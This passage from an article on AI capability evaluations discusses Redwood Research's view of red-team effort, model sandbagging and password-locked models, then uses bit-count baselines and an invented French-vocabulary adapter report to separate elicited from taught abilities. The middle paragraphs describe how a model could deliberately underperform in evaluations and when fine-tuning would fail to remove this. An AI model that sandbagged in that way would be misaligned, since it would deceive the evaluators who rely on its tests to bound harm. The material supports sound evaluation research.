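Redwood Research starts from the purpose of the evaluation, which is to put an upper bound on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment. Some of that harm would come from people who modify or misuse the model, and a developer estimates it by having a red team stand in for them. The main concern is whether the red team has at least as much skill and labour as those people. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches a lone terrorist, but it will not outmatch the entire open-source community, which keeps improving its methods after a release. For this purpose, whether the red team elicited an ability or taught it matters much less than how much skill and labour it took to find the intervention, which bits don't measure.

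The other danger is that the model performs worse in the evaluation than it will in deployment, for example because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The distinction between latent and new ability is essential here, because the model can use a latent ability in deployment without anyone supplying more information. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning rules out sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it for doing so, and training then removes the behaviour. Training on demonstrations fails the second condition if the model is better at the task than the people who wrote them. RL can fail the third if the model avoids trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. A small bit count does not show that any of these conditions is met.

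Bits might, however, help with a dilemma in Redwood Research's argument. Training on the dangerous task may teach the model to do it, but if the developer trains on different tasks, the model may sandbag only on the dangerous one. The developer might avoid both problems by training on the dangerous task with an adapter too small to hold the skill. This would not work for behaviours as simple as responding to "2024", which fit in almost any adapter.

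Redwood Research also argues that if an evaluation differs from deployment in only a few cues, little information separates the two, so gradient descent might need only a few examples to make the model act as if it were deployed. The article calls this plausible but does not claim that training works this way. The password-locked models fit the argument, since one demonstration often had the same effect as a password that nobody could have guessed. But Redwood Research cautions that such tests use models that researchers built to underperform, and can only confirm that a model has recovered a level of performance someone has already seen.

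### The missing baseline

The rule divides by $C(T_\delta)$, which nobody can measure. Concluding that a gain was elicited requires a lower bound on $C(T_\delta)$, but every program someone finds gives only an upper bound.

Controls with other models are a partial substitute. If the same adapter also reaches the target score on a copy of the model with random weights, the gain should not count as elicitation. Failure on the copy does not prove elicitation, however, because it may have a trivial cause, such as the badly scaled outputs in the memorisation experiments of Tan and colleagues.

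A weaker pretrained model is a more demanding control because it has general language skills. If an adapter adds 40 points to a strong model and 2 to a weak one, the strong model must have something the weak one lacks, though not necessarily the ability itself. In the invented word game, a model that knows many animals would succeed where one that knows few would fail, even though neither had seen the rules.

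Collections of arbitrary facts are an exception. If the answers are drawn at random, a program that reproduces them must almost always be about as long as the answer key. Vocabulary is close to this case, so the bit limit is firm there, but testing the model on words that were not in the training data is simpler and also works. That test doesn't work for arithmetic and other skills, because every example demonstrates the same method, so training on some problems can teach the model to solve the rest. Skills also have no known minimum program length, so the bit rule is weakest for the tasks that most need an alternative to testing on unseen examples.

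### A report on one adapter

Suppose a frozen model scores 2% on the test of 5,000 French words. An evaluator trains an adapter with 256 parameters, rounds each to 8 bits, and gets a score of 80%. To give the model every chance, the evaluator trained it on the same 5,000 words and kept another 1,000 aside. The report might look like this, with all figures invented or calculated for the example:

| Quantity | Result | Kind of figure | What it permits |
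|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed for 80% without a model | 36,000 | Near the minimum if translations are arbitrary | The task is too long for a small file |
| Adapter file | 2,048 bits | Strict upper limit | Most of the vocabulary was in the weights |
| Measured capacity | 500 bits | Lower bound on what the adapter can hold | The adapter may have supplied even less |
| Training labels | 50,000 bits | Upper limit | No verdict, since they could contain the whole key |
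| EDL | 300 ± 40 bits | Estimate for one training recipe | Consistent with elicitation |
| Best of 64 random seeds | 6 bits | Upper limit | Too few to change the verdict |
| Best short prompt | 320 bits, scores 60% | Upper bound at that score | Most of the gain needs no adapter |
| Words kept aside | 79% correct | Direct test | Their translations did not come from training |
| Same adapter, random weights | 0.2% correct | One training method | No sign that the task is easy |
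| Same adapter, English-only model | 4% correct | One comparison model | The difference is probably knowledge of French |
| Search | 64 training runs | Upper bound on the effort needed | Within reach of anyone with the word list |

The 36,000 bits are fewer than 80% of the full answer key because a sender who is allowed some mistakes can choose mistakes that shorten the message. For the same reason, the 2,054 bits in the file and the seed, which would store 205 words at 10 bits each, could account for up to about 410 words, or 8% of the test, with the best possible code. The adapted model gets 4,000 words right, so about 34,000 of the 36,000 bits must have come from the frozen weights.

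The ratio in the rule is 5.7%, which passes if $\varepsilon$ is 10% and fails if it is 1%. The evaluator can avoid arguing over $\varepsilon$ by reporting the 34,000 bits instead of a label. An adapter of the same size would not support such a conclusion for the letter-shifting cipher, because 2,048 bits are enough to describe the cipher several times over. The evaluator would have to sample the frozen model's own attempts at the cipher or search its pretraining data for examples.
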